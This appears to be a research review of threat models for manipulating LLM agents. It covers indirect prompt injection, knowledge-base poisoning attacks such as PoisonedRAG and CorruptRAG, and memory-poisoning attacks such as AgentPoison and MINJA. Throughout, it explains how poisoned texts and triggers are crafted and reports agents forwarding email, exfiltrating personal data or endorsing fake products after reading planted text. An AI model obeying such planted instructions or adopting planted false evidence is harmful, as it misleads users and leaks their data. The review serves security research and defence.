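# Threat models for manipulating LLM agents: what attackers can write, what gets retrieved, and which assumptions are realistic

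## What an attacker must achieve to manipulate an agent

An AI agent is a large language model that works through a task in several steps, searching, reading the results and calling tools such as an email program or a command line. Strangers wrote much of what it reads, and an attacker who gets text in front of it may be able to change what it tells its user or does on the user's behalf. Researchers have published such attacks since at least early 2023. A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows, can do and cannot do. Published threat models differ a great deal. In some, the attacker can place text in the agent's own database, while in others the attacker can only publish a web page and hope that a search finds it, so a success rate from the first setting is a poor guide to the second.

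### How outside text reaches the model

A language model's knowledge stops at the end of its training, so developers connect it to outside documents. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, named the usual method retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system has a retriever, which selects documents from a large collection (the corpus), and a generator, a language model that writes an answer with the question and those documents in its input. Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages and trained their system with only five or ten passages per question. They could update the system's knowledge by replacing the corpus. An attacker who can alter the documents can therefore change the answers without touching the model.

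Retrievers of this type match meanings instead of exact words. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and according to OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, a small distance between two vectors suggests that the texts are closely related. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a query with vector u and a document with vector v it is

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

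a number between −1 and 1 that rises as the vectors point more nearly the same way. The system ranks the documents by this number and passes only the K highest, the top-K, to the model. Chang, Bao and colleagues, in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, mostly worked with K = 5. At that setting a document in sixth place might as well not exist.

In one example, an employee asks an office assistant to check her emails about the reimbursement process and summarize them. The assistant embeds the request, fetches the nearest emails and puts them into the model's input. The model then writes the summary or, if it has tools, may send a message or run a program.

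In its guide for website owners, Google says its AI search features find pages through its ordinary search index and ranking systems. The model also writes extra queries, a technique Google calls query fan-out. For example, a question about a lawn full of weeds might lead it to search for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. Anthropic contrasts traditional RAG, which fetches the passages most similar to one query, with its own agentic research system, where each finding can shape the next search. An attacker who wants to appear in these searches therefore has to match queries written by the model, not the user.

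Even when a search returns a page containing the attacker's text, that text may not reach the model. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies three open-source agents that search the web and write reports with citations. Reddit blocks the simple page requests these agents make, so for Reddit threads they work from the search engine's snippet, which is about 25 words long. When full pages are available, one agent cuts the combined text to 1,000 words per turn of its internal conversation, and another keeps only the three most similar chunks for each section of its report.

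### Indirect prompt injection

Before 2023, work on hostile prompts mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that someone else could attack by planting instructions in outside content that a model reads while working for a user. They named this indirect prompt injection. The attack works because the user's request and the fetched page both reach the model as natural-language text, and nothing dependable separates material to read from instructions to follow. The paper compares processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code.

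Planted content has steered real applications, including Microsoft's Bing Chat when it ran on GPT-4. In one test, Bing Chat used small talk to try to get a user's real name. The planted text specified only the goal, and the model generated the persuasion techniques. A mock email assistant read a hostile message and forwarded it to the contacts in the address book. Another mock application saved part of the attack to its long-term memory, which compromised it again in a later session.

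Greshake and colleagues delivered the planted text to the models themselves. To avoid planting anything on the public web, they put their instructions into local web pages and opened them in a browser whose Bing Chat sidebar could read the current page. In their mock applications, the search tool returned content they had prepared. The experiments therefore showed that a model could obey planted text once it had read it, but not how often a model would come across such text in ordinary use. They also reported no success rate, explaining that measuring one across open-ended conversations would be a complex project in itself. Their tests on the coding assistant GitHub Copilot gave some reason for caution about whether models obey the planted text they read, because the injections were much less effective inside larger programs.

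*Rag 'n Roll* (2024), an early attempt to test complete RAG applications, noted that researchers had still mainly studied indirect injection in isolation. Chang and colleagues later listed the shortcuts that experimenters had used to get malicious text retrieved. Some had the user ask about the "latest email" and made the malicious message the latest one. Others built a corpus around a single malicious text, or required the user's question to contain trigger words that the attacker had chosen. These shortcuts matter because, as Chang and colleagues also found, ordinary queries rarely retrieve malicious text unless someone has optimized it for retrieval.

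### The four steps and their probabilities

For an attack to work from beginning to end, four things have to happen:

1. **Written (W).** The text gets into a source that the agent could read, and stays there.
2. **Indexed or ingested (I).** A search engine or database stores a copy.
3. **Returned (R).** A query that a user or agent really makes brings the text back and into the model's input.
4. **Adopted (A).** The agent uses the text in the way the attacker wanted.

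The probability of success is the product of the four, each one conditional on the steps before it:

P(success) = P(W) × P(I given W) × P(R given W, I) × P(A given W, I, R)

This is the ordinary chain rule of probability, and it does not require the steps to be independent.

Take an invented case. A fraudster owns a website and publishes a page that praises a fake tax-refund service. Nobody can stop the fraudster from writing on their own site, so P(W) is 1. Suppose that the search engine indexes such a page nine times in ten, that the page comes back for 5% of real queries on the subject, and that an agent which reads it recommends the service 80% of the time. Then

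1 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.036, or 3.6%.

An experimenter who pastes the same page directly into the agent's input would report 80%. Researchers usually call this figure the attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the attacker reaches the goal under the experiment's assumptions. This experiment assumes that the first three steps succeed, so its result is 22 times the real rate. The 80% is a valid measurement of adoption, but it is misleading as an estimate of the risk to a user.

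An attacker would gain more by raising the page's return rate than by making the page more persuasive. Raising the return rate from 5% to 50% would raise the total from 3.6% to 36%, while a page so persuasive that every agent believed it would raise the total only to 4.5%. Even 3.6% is harmful, since it means about 360 bad recommendations over 10,000 queries.

An agent that searches repeatedly gives the page more chances to be returned. If it made ten searches, each with an independent 5% chance of returning the page, at least one would succeed about 40% of the time, and the total would rise to roughly 29%. Real searches are far from independent, though. Zhang and colleagues grouped 176 questions into 11 topics and found that, for each of three agents, at least ten topics had a page of user-written content that was returned for two or more questions. Such a page can have a high chance of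 being returned, while a new page on an unknown site may have almost none. The first step therefore trades off against the third. Attackers fully control their own sites but struggle to get them returned, whereas a popular Reddit thread is returned often but has moderators who may delete the attacker's comment.

Indexing is uncertain too. In its account of how search works, Google says it doesn't guarantee that it will crawl, index or show a page, even if the page follows all the rules, and it lists low-quality content as a common reason for indexing problems. A comment added to an existing page can't be indexed until the crawler returns, which can take from several days to several months according to Google's *AI features and your website*. An attacker may find it easier to get text indexed in a private system, for instance if it indexes every message that arrives in a mailbox.

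Zhang and colleagues come closest to measuring the whole chain. They split the chance that a report mentions the attacker's product into the chance that the agent receives the altered text and the chance that it mentions the product after receiving it. With one altered page per topic, an agent called Co-STORM received the text in 60.6% of runs and mentioned the product in 30.7% of all runs, or about 51% of the runs in which it received the text.

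Even this test skipped some of the attacker's steps. To keep false content off the live web, Zhang and colleagues ran software between the agent and the search engine to add the attacker's sentence whenever the real search returned the chosen page. This assumes that a real comment would survive moderation and that the search engine would pick that comment for its 25-word snippet. They also selected topics where user-written pages were likely to appear, and for each topic they altered the page that the agent had retrieved most often in earlier runs. The 60.6% figure therefore applies to a well-chosen page and would be lower for an arbitrary one.

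### Four questions for any threat model

Zhang and colleagues observe that studies of RAG poisoning, in which the attacker adds documents to a corpus, generally assume the attacker has write access. Studies of generative engine optimization, which means writing pages so that AI search services cite them more, largely assume the pages will be retrieved. Four questions help make such assumptions explicit.

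An attacker may be able to write a record in a company database, an email to the victim, a comment below someone else's article, or their own website. These differ in the resources they require and in who can remove the text.

The attacker's text must reach the agent, which might happen through a similarity search, a web search, or a user opening the page. In some experiments, the experimenter gives the text to the agent directly.

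Attacks differ in what the attacker must know about the model and the user's question. A white-box attacker can inspect a model's internal parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. Knowing the user's question matters at least as much as access to the model. Chang and colleagues assume that the attacker has a target query in mind and can send texts to the embedding model but cannot read the corpus. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the attacker needs only to know the topic and have access to the search engine the agent uses.

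Experiments count outcomes of very different severity as successful attacks. The mildest is a wrong answer, as when Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studies endorsement, where the agent turns an attacker's claim into its own recommendation. The claim then carries the agent's authority, and the user may never look at the page it came from. A harmful action is worse still, because an agent that copies private login keys to a stranger's server has done the damage before anyone reads its answer. The line between endorsement and action is not perfectly sharp, since an agent may recommend software by giving the command to install it, which then only has to be run. Zhang and colleagues count any report that contains the product's name as a success, even if the report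 warns against the product.

### Instructions and evidence

Planted text can manipulate an agent in two ways. A planted instruction tells the model to do something, such as ignore other sources or forward a message. Planted evidence is a false statement about the subject of the search, such as an invented review or statistic, and it works if the agent treats it as true. Zhang and colleagues added one sentence to a Reddit snippet, advising diners near Austin to choose a Mexican restaurant that does not exist. Co-STORM then produced a report that described the restaurant as "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit page.

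The distinction between planted instructions and false evidence matters for defence. A restaurant review has no legitimate reason to contain orders to an AI system, and developers can train a model to disregard any command that appears inside a document. But false evidence looks like the material the agent was searching for. Chen and colleagues note that an agent may reject a planted instruction and still use a fabricated fact in its answer.

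Chen and colleagues also directly compared commands to the agent with false statements posing as facts. They hid the text in parts of a web page that a browser does not display, and changed only the wording. Across 13 language models and 44 questions, the commands produced the attacker's recommendation in 2 of 572 trials (0.3%) and the false facts in 14 of 572 (2.4%). Gemini-3-Flash accounted for 8 of those 14, and 8 of the 13 models never produced the recommendation with either version. The difference is in the expected direction but rests on few cases. Both figures also measure only adoption, because Chen and colleagues assumed what they call placement success and put the attacker's page at the top of the search results themselves.

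## PoisonedRAG: adding false texts to a knowledge base

An attacker with write access to a RAG system's corpus can plant false evidence there and wait for the retriever to find it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024; published at USENIX Security 2025) gave this attack its standard form. The attacker picks a target question and a false answer, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook", and adds a few short texts to the corpus for each question. The attacker can't read the corpus or query the language model. Of the four steps from writing to adoption, the paper assumes that the first two succeed and measures the last two in its experiments.

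### Two conditions for a malicious text

In PoisonedRAG, the attacker wants the model to answer a question Q with a false answer R. A malicious text P meets the retrieval condition if it is among the K texts most similar to Q. It meets the generation condition if the model answers R when P is the only text in its context. The context usually contains other texts too, but Zou and colleagues reason that a text that produces R on its own is also more likely to produce it alongside others.

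The two conditions can pull against each other. A copy of the question is as similar to the question as a text can be, but it contains no answer. A fluent false statement contains the answer but may rank too low. Zou and colleagues therefore join two parts,

P = S ⊕ I,

where I carries the false claim, S gets the text retrieved, and ⊕ means putting one after the other. They had GPT-4 write I in about 30 words and checked whether a model that read only I gave the false answer. If it didn't, GPT-4 tried again. On average this took between one and three attempts per text.

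The choice of S depends on what the attacker knows about the embedding model. In the black-box variant the attacker can neither inspect nor query it, and S is simply the question itself. In the white-box variant the attacker has its parameters and looks for

S = argmax over S′ of sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(S′ ⊕ I)),

where f_Q and f_T turn the question and the text into vectors. The search starts from the question and swaps words to raise the similarity, which tends to leave S as a string of disconnected words. White-box access is plausible for some products, since NVIDIA's ChatRTX uses a publicly available embedding model by default.

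Zou and colleagues also tested the two parts, the question and the false claims, separately. On one dataset, copies of the question alone filled all five retrieved places but produced the false answer for only 3% of questions. The false claims alone filled about half of the places and succeeded for 69% of questions. Putting the question in front of the claims raised this to 97%. On another dataset, the claims alone succeeded every time.

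### Results on models from 2023 and earlier

The experiments used three collections of questions with matching corpora. Natural Questions and HotpotQA draw on Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO draws on web pages found through Bing. From each, Zou and colleagues took 100 questions with short factual answers, added five malicious texts per question, and set K to 5. With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the results were:

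| Dataset | Clean texts in the corpus | Success, black-box | Success, white-box | Success against an agent, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% | 97% | 72% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% | 94% | 58% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% | 90% | 52% |

PoisonedRAG's main result is a 90% attack success rate in a corpus of millions of texts. Black-box success ranged from 88% to 99% across the eight models tested, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems.

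Access to the embedding model's parameters hardly helped the attacker, and on HotpotQA it made the attack slightly less effective. Keeping the embedding model secret therefore offers little protection, at least when the attacker knows the question.

The attack succeeded less often against the agent than against plain RAG. The agent used ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and searching until it has an answer. Zou and colleagues don't explain the lower success rates. One likely reason is that such an agent writes its own search phrases, such as the name of a television series and a season number, while the malicious text opens with the user's full question.

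PoisonedRAG counts an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the output, which is somewhat generous. Checking the answers by hand lowered the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions from 97% to 92%. In one miscounted case, GPT-4 named John Williams as the composer of *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe" and then correctly named Andrew Lloyd Webber.

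The attack had almost no effect on questions it didn't target. Of 1,000 such questions, 0.3% retrieved a malicious text from the black-box attack, and none got a different answer because of it. An operator who spot-checks a poisoned system with ordinary questions would probably not notice the attack.

### Outnumbering the correct documents

The attacker adds five texts to a knowledge base of millions, but the model receives only the five texts that are retrieved. On Natural Questions, 96% of those came from the attacker. The size of the knowledge base matters for how hard it is to get a text retrieved, but it doesn't show that the model ignored a large body of correct evidence, because almost none reached the model.

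Zou and colleagues fixed the number of malicious texts among the five retrieved and measured how often the black-box attack succeeded. With one malicious text, it succeeded 48% of the time on Natural Questions, 54% on HotpotQA and 44% on MS-MARCO. With three, the success rate was 78–84% across the datasets, and with five it was 99–100%.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2025) objects that attackers often can't add enough texts to outnumber the correct ones, and that a cluster of similar additions is easier to detect. For most of the 50 Natural Questions queries it checked, fewer than three of the top five texts supported the correct answer, so five added texts easily outnumber them. A single added text still succeeded about half the time, so the paper goes too far in saying that PoisonedRAG works only when its texts are in the majority.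 But losing the majority does roughly halve the success rate.

Their alternative, CorruptRAG, adds one text per question. Like PoisonedRAG's texts, it contains the question, but it also presents the correct answer as outdated. Against four OpenAI models from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, CorruptRAG succeeded for 84–98% of questions. The black-box version of PoisonedRAG, limited to one text per question, succeeded for 52–83%.

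To use a single text, the attacker now has to know the correct answer, which is easy to find for a phone's release date but much harder for a company's internal refund limit. Zhang, Chen and colleagues suggest that the attacker can ask the RAG system beforehand, which is hard to reconcile with their assumption that the attacker can't query its language model. An outsider may have no way to find the answer in a closed system.

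### Successors from 2026

Most later attacks use only one text. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, question two further assumptions. RAG systems usually cut documents into chunks before indexing them, which may split the malicious text. Users also seldom phrase a question exactly as the attacker expected. Hu and colleagues trained a small language model to write texts that still work when they are split or the question is reworded. On questions about Harry Potter, with Llama3-8b as the target, their texts succeeded 88% of the time, against 54% for the best earlier attack. Rewording the question reduced Confundo's success by 7% and that of the earlier attacks by 40–50%.

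Other researchers found that rewording weakened the attack far less. In Zou and colleagues' test, it lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, and in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' test, the one-text version fell only from 69% to 65%. The results may differ because the standard datasets consist of short passages that don't need to be split. It is still unclear how much an attacker depends on the exact wording.

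*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses one text and no queries to the target system. The text gives a made-up account of how the old answer was replaced and attributes the new one to a list of authorities. The attack succeeded for 61–91% of questions on four small models. For Natural Questions, however, the corpus contained only 115–127 clean passages and 100 malicious ones. Nearly half of it was malicious, so retrieval was almost guaranteed. In the MS-MARCO corpus, which had 9,139 clean passages, a malicious text reached the top five for only 66% of questions, and success fell to 61–63%.

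In *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can query the system. The attacker first asks six questions to find out what the system treats as true, which sources it treats as reliable and where its evidence is thin, then writes one text and asks once more to check whether it worked. On the full corpora, with LLaMA-3.1-8B as the target, this attack succeeded for 82% of questions on Natural Questions, 82% on HotpotQA and 40% on MS-MARCO. PoisonedRAG, also limited to one text, reached 34%, 33% and 14%, respectively.

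The six questions may have contributed little. Removing them lowered the attack's success rate by 9 percentage points on Natural Questions and 5 on HotpotQA, and raised it by 1 on MS-MARCO. None of these differences was statistically significant. Acknowledging the correct answer before replacing it made a larger difference. On Natural Questions, texts that didn't mention the correct answer succeeded only 60% of the time.

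*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) again uses more than one text, this time to get past filters that examine documents one at a time. The attack splits the false claim between two documents, neither of which states it, and leaves the model to draw the conclusion. The attacker uses queries to tune the wording. Against one such filter on Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 72.3% of the time, while earlier attacks reached at most 16.7%.

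*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) provides the broadest comparison of one-text attacks, testing five of them on eight models. The paper's own attack names the correct answer and gives a reason to reject it. On GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model tested, one-text PoisonedRAG still succeeded for 46% of questions on Natural Questions, 46% on HotpotQA and 30% on MS-MARCO. CorruptRAG succeeded for 76%, 91% and 69%, respectively.

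| Attack | Texts per question | Queries to the target system | Reported success without defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues | 5 | None | 88–99%, eight older models, black-box |
| CorruptRAG, Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 1 | None, unless needed to learn the correct answer | 84–98%, four OpenAI models |
| Confundo, Hu and colleagues | 1 | None | 88%, Harry Potter questions, one model |
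| ToxicRAG, Lu and colleagues | 1 | None | 61–91%, four small models, reduced corpora |
| DenialRAG, Zhurekbay and colleagues | 1 | None | 31–94%, eight models |
| Logic Hijacking, Zhao and colleagues | 1 | 7 | 24–82%, four open models |
| InceptionRAG, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | 2 | Yes, to tune the wording | Over 80% |

The figures in the last column can't be used to rank the attacks, because the models, corpora and scoring all differ. For one-text PoisonedRAG against LLaMA-3.1-8B, Zhurekbay and colleagues report success rates of 56%, 55% and 47% on three datasets, while Zhao and colleagues report 34%, 33% and 14% on the same datasets. Zhurekbay and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the output. Zhao and colleagues had another language model judge whether the output endorsed the false answer, and this stricter test probably explains part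 of the gap.

Newer models were not consistently safer in the DenialRAG comparison. One-text PoisonedRAG succeeded more often against GPT-5.2 than against the older GPT-4o on all three datasets. Planted instructions also succeeded against GPT-5.2 91–99% of the time. Chen and colleagues had found that false facts in web pages were somewhat more effective than commands, so the better kind of text seems to depend on the model and the setting.

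### Filtering and cross-checking what the retriever returns

Once a malicious text is in the corpus, the operator can still try to remove it after retrieval or limit its influence. Zou and colleagues tried four simple defences. Rewording the question, described above, helped a little. Deleting exact duplicates did nothing because GPT-4 had written each malicious text separately. Filtering by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, couldn't remove the malicious texts without also discarding many clean ones.

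Retrieving more texts was a more effective defence. With K raised to 50, the five malicious texts made up about a tenth of what the model read, and attack success on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%. However, the model has to process ten times as much text for every question. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested a strengthened version of this defence on Natural Questions. It cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG with one malicious text from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG still succeeded about 80% of the time. A malicious text that explains away the correct answer seems to work even when legitimate texts outnumber it.

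CorruptRAG's texts are also hard to detect because they look like honest corrections. A language model that Zhang, Chen and colleagues used as a detector caught 95% of planted instructions with 1% false alarms, but only 10% of CorruptRAG's texts with 20% false alarms.

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested more elaborate defences on six models. InstructRAG tells the model to be sceptical of the retrieved texts. TrustRAG groups the texts and discards those that conflict with the others or with what the model already knows. RobustRAG divides the texts into separate groups, gets an answer from each and takes a vote, and AstuteRAG has the model reconcile the texts with its own knowledge before it answers. For their own attack on Natural Questions, success rates were:

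| Target model | No defence | Reworded question | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | RobustRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 89% | 78% | 86% | 53% | 17% | 77% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79% | 64% | 18% | 41% | 12% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 55% | 19% | 36% | 15% | 8% |

Voting was the most dependable defence. Under RobustRAG, which uses voting, no attack succeeded more than 22% of the time on Natural Questions or MS-MARCO with any of the six models, although some reached 44% on HotpotQA. Voting works because a single text can corrupt only one group, so it should fail against an attacker who controls most of the retrieved texts, as in the original PoisonedRAG setting. These experiments allowed the attacker only one text. The number of texts an attacker can write therefore affects which defences are worth having.

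AstuteRAG cut the success rate of every attack on GPT-5.2 to 12% or less. But the benchmark questions concern public facts that a strong model has often learned in training. Companies build RAG systems largely for facts that no model has learned, such as their own prices and procedures, so the model can't check the documents against what it already knows. The benchmark results are probably too optimistic for those systems.

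### Who can add documents

All of these experiments start with the malicious text already in the corpus. Whether a real deployment would give an attacker the write access to put it there depends on where the corpus comes from. Lu and colleagues say this question is outside the scope of their evaluation.

Anyone can edit most of Wikipedia, but volunteers revert bad edits. Zou and colleagues respond to this objection by citing *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023), which conservatively estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. That study concerned model training data. Many developers download Wikipedia as a complete copy, which its operators publish on a regular schedule. An attacker who can predict when an article will be copied can edit it just beforehand, and the copy will keep the edit even if volunteers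 revert it an hour later.

The estimate applies to RAG systems that load such copies. It doesn't apply to an agent that reads the live site, where the edit disappears as soon as someone reverts it, or to a system that uses a copy made years ago, which new edits can't change. Zou and colleagues got 94–100% success in the black-box setting against a chatbot built on the December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, the same one that Lewis and colleagues had used, but they inserted the texts into their own database. A real attacker would have had to edit Wikipedia in 2018 or wait for the operator to load a newer copy.

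Suppose an edit to a randomly chosen article has a 6.5% chance of surviving into the copy, and the attacker makes five edits in five different articles. If the edits survive independently, the chance that all five survive is 0.065⁵, or about one in 860,000, and the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.935⁵, or about 29%. The attacker could put all five texts into one article, but several paragraphs that each open with the same question would look strange to any editor. Attacks that need only one text therefore suit Wikipedia much better than the original attack with five.

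When a knowledge base is built from scraped websites, an attacker can always publish a page, but the operator decides which pages to collect. Hu and colleagues' threat model assumes that the target system will ingest the attacker's documents. This is reasonable if the operator collects whole forums or review sites where anyone can post. If the operator scrapes only a fixed list of official sites, a new page on an unknown domain never enters the corpus, however well written it is.

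**Company knowledge bases.** Zou and colleagues mention insiders, who often do have write access to a company's knowledge base. Many employees and contractors can add pages to an internal wiki, and suppliers send documents that the company may index automatically. An insider could falsify the official page directly, but adding a separate text leaves that page intact, so colleagues who open it see nothing wrong while the assistant gives the false answer to whoever asks the target question. However, the edit history will usually include the insider's account name. Outsiders can add text without an account if the system also indexes incoming email, or if an agent saves what it reads to its own memory.

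**Curated collections.** Editors decide what goes into a database of statutes, medical guidelines or journal articles. To add a false text, an outsider would have to deceive an editor, take over an editor's account or compromise a supplier. The success rates above apply here only after a serious security breach. The operator can reduce the risk most by controlling who may add documents and recording where each one came from.

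## AgentPoison and later attacks: writing to an agent's memory

An agent's long-term memory is a corpus that the agent writes itself. During or after a session, the agent saves facts about the user, records of finished tasks or procedures for repeating them. In later sessions it retrieves the entries that seem relevant and puts them into the model's input. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe this cycle with two equations:

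M_t = U(M_(t−1), τ_t) and c_t = ρ(M_(t−1), x_t).

Here τ_t is everything that happened in session t, including the emails and web pages the agent read, and U turns it into the updated memory M_t. At the start of a session, ρ selects the entries c_t that fit the user's request x_t. An attacker who gets text into one session may therefore influence many later ones without direct access to the database. The earliest attack on agent memory instead assumed write access, and later studies assumed the attacker had less access.

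### AgentPoison: planted records and a trigger

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack in which the attacker adds a few records to an agent's memory or knowledge base. Each record pairs a request with a solution, which the agent uses as a worked example. The poisoned records have a short trigger phrase in the request and a harmful action in the solution, such as a sudden stop for a driving agent. When a user's request contains the trigger, the agent retrieves the poisoned records and imitates them. Otherwise it behaves almost normally.

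A PoisonedRAG text has to meet its retrieval and generation conditions for one question, whereas AgentPoison's records have to work for any request that contains the trigger. The attacker therefore searches for a trigger x that moves every request into the same, otherwise empty region of the embedding space. The search minimizes

−D(x) + λ·S(x),

where D is the average distance between requests with the trigger and the cluster centres of ordinary requests, S is the average distance between requests with the trigger and their own mean, and λ sets the balance. Further constraints keep the phrase readable and make the model likely to choose the harmful action. The search uses the embedding model's parameters, although the resulting triggers often worked with other embedding models too.

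Chen, Xiang and colleagues attacked three agents, running on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 models:

| Agent | Entries in memory or knowledge base | Poisoned records | Retrieval | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver (driving) | 23,000 | 20 | 78–84% | 55–60% |
| ReAct (question answering) | 10,000 | 4 | 58–67% | 59–73% |
| EHRAgent (health records) | about 700 | 2 | 97–100% | 54–69% |

On average, 81.2% of requests with the trigger retrieved only poisoned records, and 62.6% ended in the intended harm, such as a collision. The paper's abstract reports an average attack success rate above 80%, which fits only the retrieval figure. It also reports a poisoning rate below 0.1%, which is correct for the first two agents, but EHRAgent's two poisoned records in about 700 are nearly 0.3%. EHRAgent normally starts with four records, and the researchers enlarged its memory because almost every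 attack they tried worked against such a small memory.

AgentPoison's attacker needs both direct write access to the memory, which an outsider normally lacks, and influence over what somebody else types. Users won't type the trigger by accident, because the search for a trigger moves it away from ordinary requests. The 62.6% applies only to requests that contain the trigger. If one request in 10,000 contained it, about six in 100,000 of all requests would end in harm.

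*MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an attacker could get a trigger into a victim's request by putting it in a document that the victim asks the agent to summarize, or by choosing a phrase that suits the victim's habits. But an attacker who controls that document could often plant the harmful instruction there directly, so the main advantage of a trigger is that it may look more innocent than the instruction.

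Wang and colleagues also found that AgentPoison's success depends on how the memory stores text. Some memory systems use a language model to extract facts from a conversation and rewrite them before saving. The researchers adapted AgentPoison to plant its records through conversation. It succeeded 43–72% of the time when the system stored text unchanged, but at most 2% of the time on LangMem and Mem0, which rewrite it. These systems discarded the trigger as noise, reworded it, or saved it separately from the harmful content. Wang and colleagues designed their own attack to survive rewriting by making the trigger resemble a name and linking it to the false claim. It succeeded 77–95% of the time on three rewriting systems.

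### Exposed storage

*Context manipulation attacks* (Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) also assumes that the attacker can write directly to the agent's memory, but its attack needs no trigger because the agent consults its stored plan or history at every step. The paper studies two web-browsing agents, Browser-use and Agent-E, which store their progress or plan while they work. The attacker can change this stored context but not the user's request or the web pages.

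They argue that an attacker could get this access through unprotected files on the user's device, a third-party cloud service or a compromised browser extension. They cite a publicly accessible DeepSeek database that contained chat contexts and access keys as evidence that such storage can be exposed. In their experiments, however, they inserted the malicious steps themselves.

The attacker's goal was to send the user's name, address and date of birth to an outside website. Two defences, security instructions and markers around web content, greatly reduced ordinary prompt injection. Attacks that corrupted the agent's context still succeeded in 46% of trials on Agent-E and 63% on Browser-use. The defences apply to content arriving from the web, but the agent treats its own plan as trustworthy.

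A real attacker would have to read the session as well as edit it, because a language model wrote each malicious step to fit the user's task and the agent's progress so far. Someone with that much access to a browser might be able to steal the data without involving the agent.

### MINJA: an ordinary user of a shared memory

In MINJA, the attack in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose users all share one memory. The attacker can only send requests and read the answers, and needs no direct access to the memory store.

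Suppose the attacker wants a medical agent to confuse patient A with patient B. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a false explanation that A's data is now stored under B. The agent reasons that it should look up B, and saves the request together with this reasoning. The attacker gradually shortens the explanation in further requests, until the saved request looks ordinary but the saved reasoning still leads to B. When a clinician later asks about A, the agent retrieves these records as examples and looks up the wrong patient. Patient A's number has the same role as AgentPoison's trigger, but the clinician would include it in an ordinary request anyway.

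Agents for health records, shopping and general questions produced the malicious reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's requests and later reproduced it for 76.8% of the victims' requests. The second rate varied by setting, from an average of 57% for swapping patients in one hospital database to 99% for redirecting purchases in a simulated shop.

These memories started out empty or with four genuine records. Dong and colleagues then mixed the attack with other users' requests, none of which mentioned the victim's patient, product or other chosen term. When they increased these requests from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 31% in the patient-swapping test but stayed above 80% in two other settings.

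Genuine records about the same patient seem to make a larger difference. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack with GPT-4o-mini. It succeeded 62% of the time with an empty memory, but 6.67% of the time after they added six genuine records, two of them about the victim. The size of the drop is uncertain because they tested only one pair of patients and sent two attack requests per trial, compared with Dong and colleagues' 15. Still, a hospital agent in regular use would hold many genuine records about the patients staff ask about most.

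MINJA fails if every user has a separate memory, unless the attacker takes over the victim's account. Some workplace agents share memory between users. Wang et al. give the example of Anthropic's Claude Tag, where one agent serves all members of a Slack channel and remembers the channel's context. An attacker there would have to be a colleague or control a colleague's account.

### Sleeper memory poisoning: a document or an email

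The attack in *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) works even when each user has a separate memory. The attacker can only prepare a document, web page or code repository. When a user asks an assistant to process it, planted text makes the assistant save a false memory about the user, for example that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. The paper calls this sleeper memory poisoning because the memory does nothing until a later conversation makes it relevant. The attacker can't see the memory or take part in that conversation.

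Pulipaka and colleagues tested each stage separately. For false memories meant to change an agent's actions, the results were:

| Model | Written | Retrieved for a related request | Acted on after retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

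The paper's headline figure of 60–89%, shown in the last column, excludes attacks that failed at writing or retrieval. The estimated success rate from writing to action was 3–66% for related requests, depending on the model. For unrelated requests it was at most 5%, because the assistant seldom retrieved the false memory and usually ignored it when it did. False memories about the user's preferences or beliefs were easier to plant, and 41–74% of these attacks affected a related conversation.

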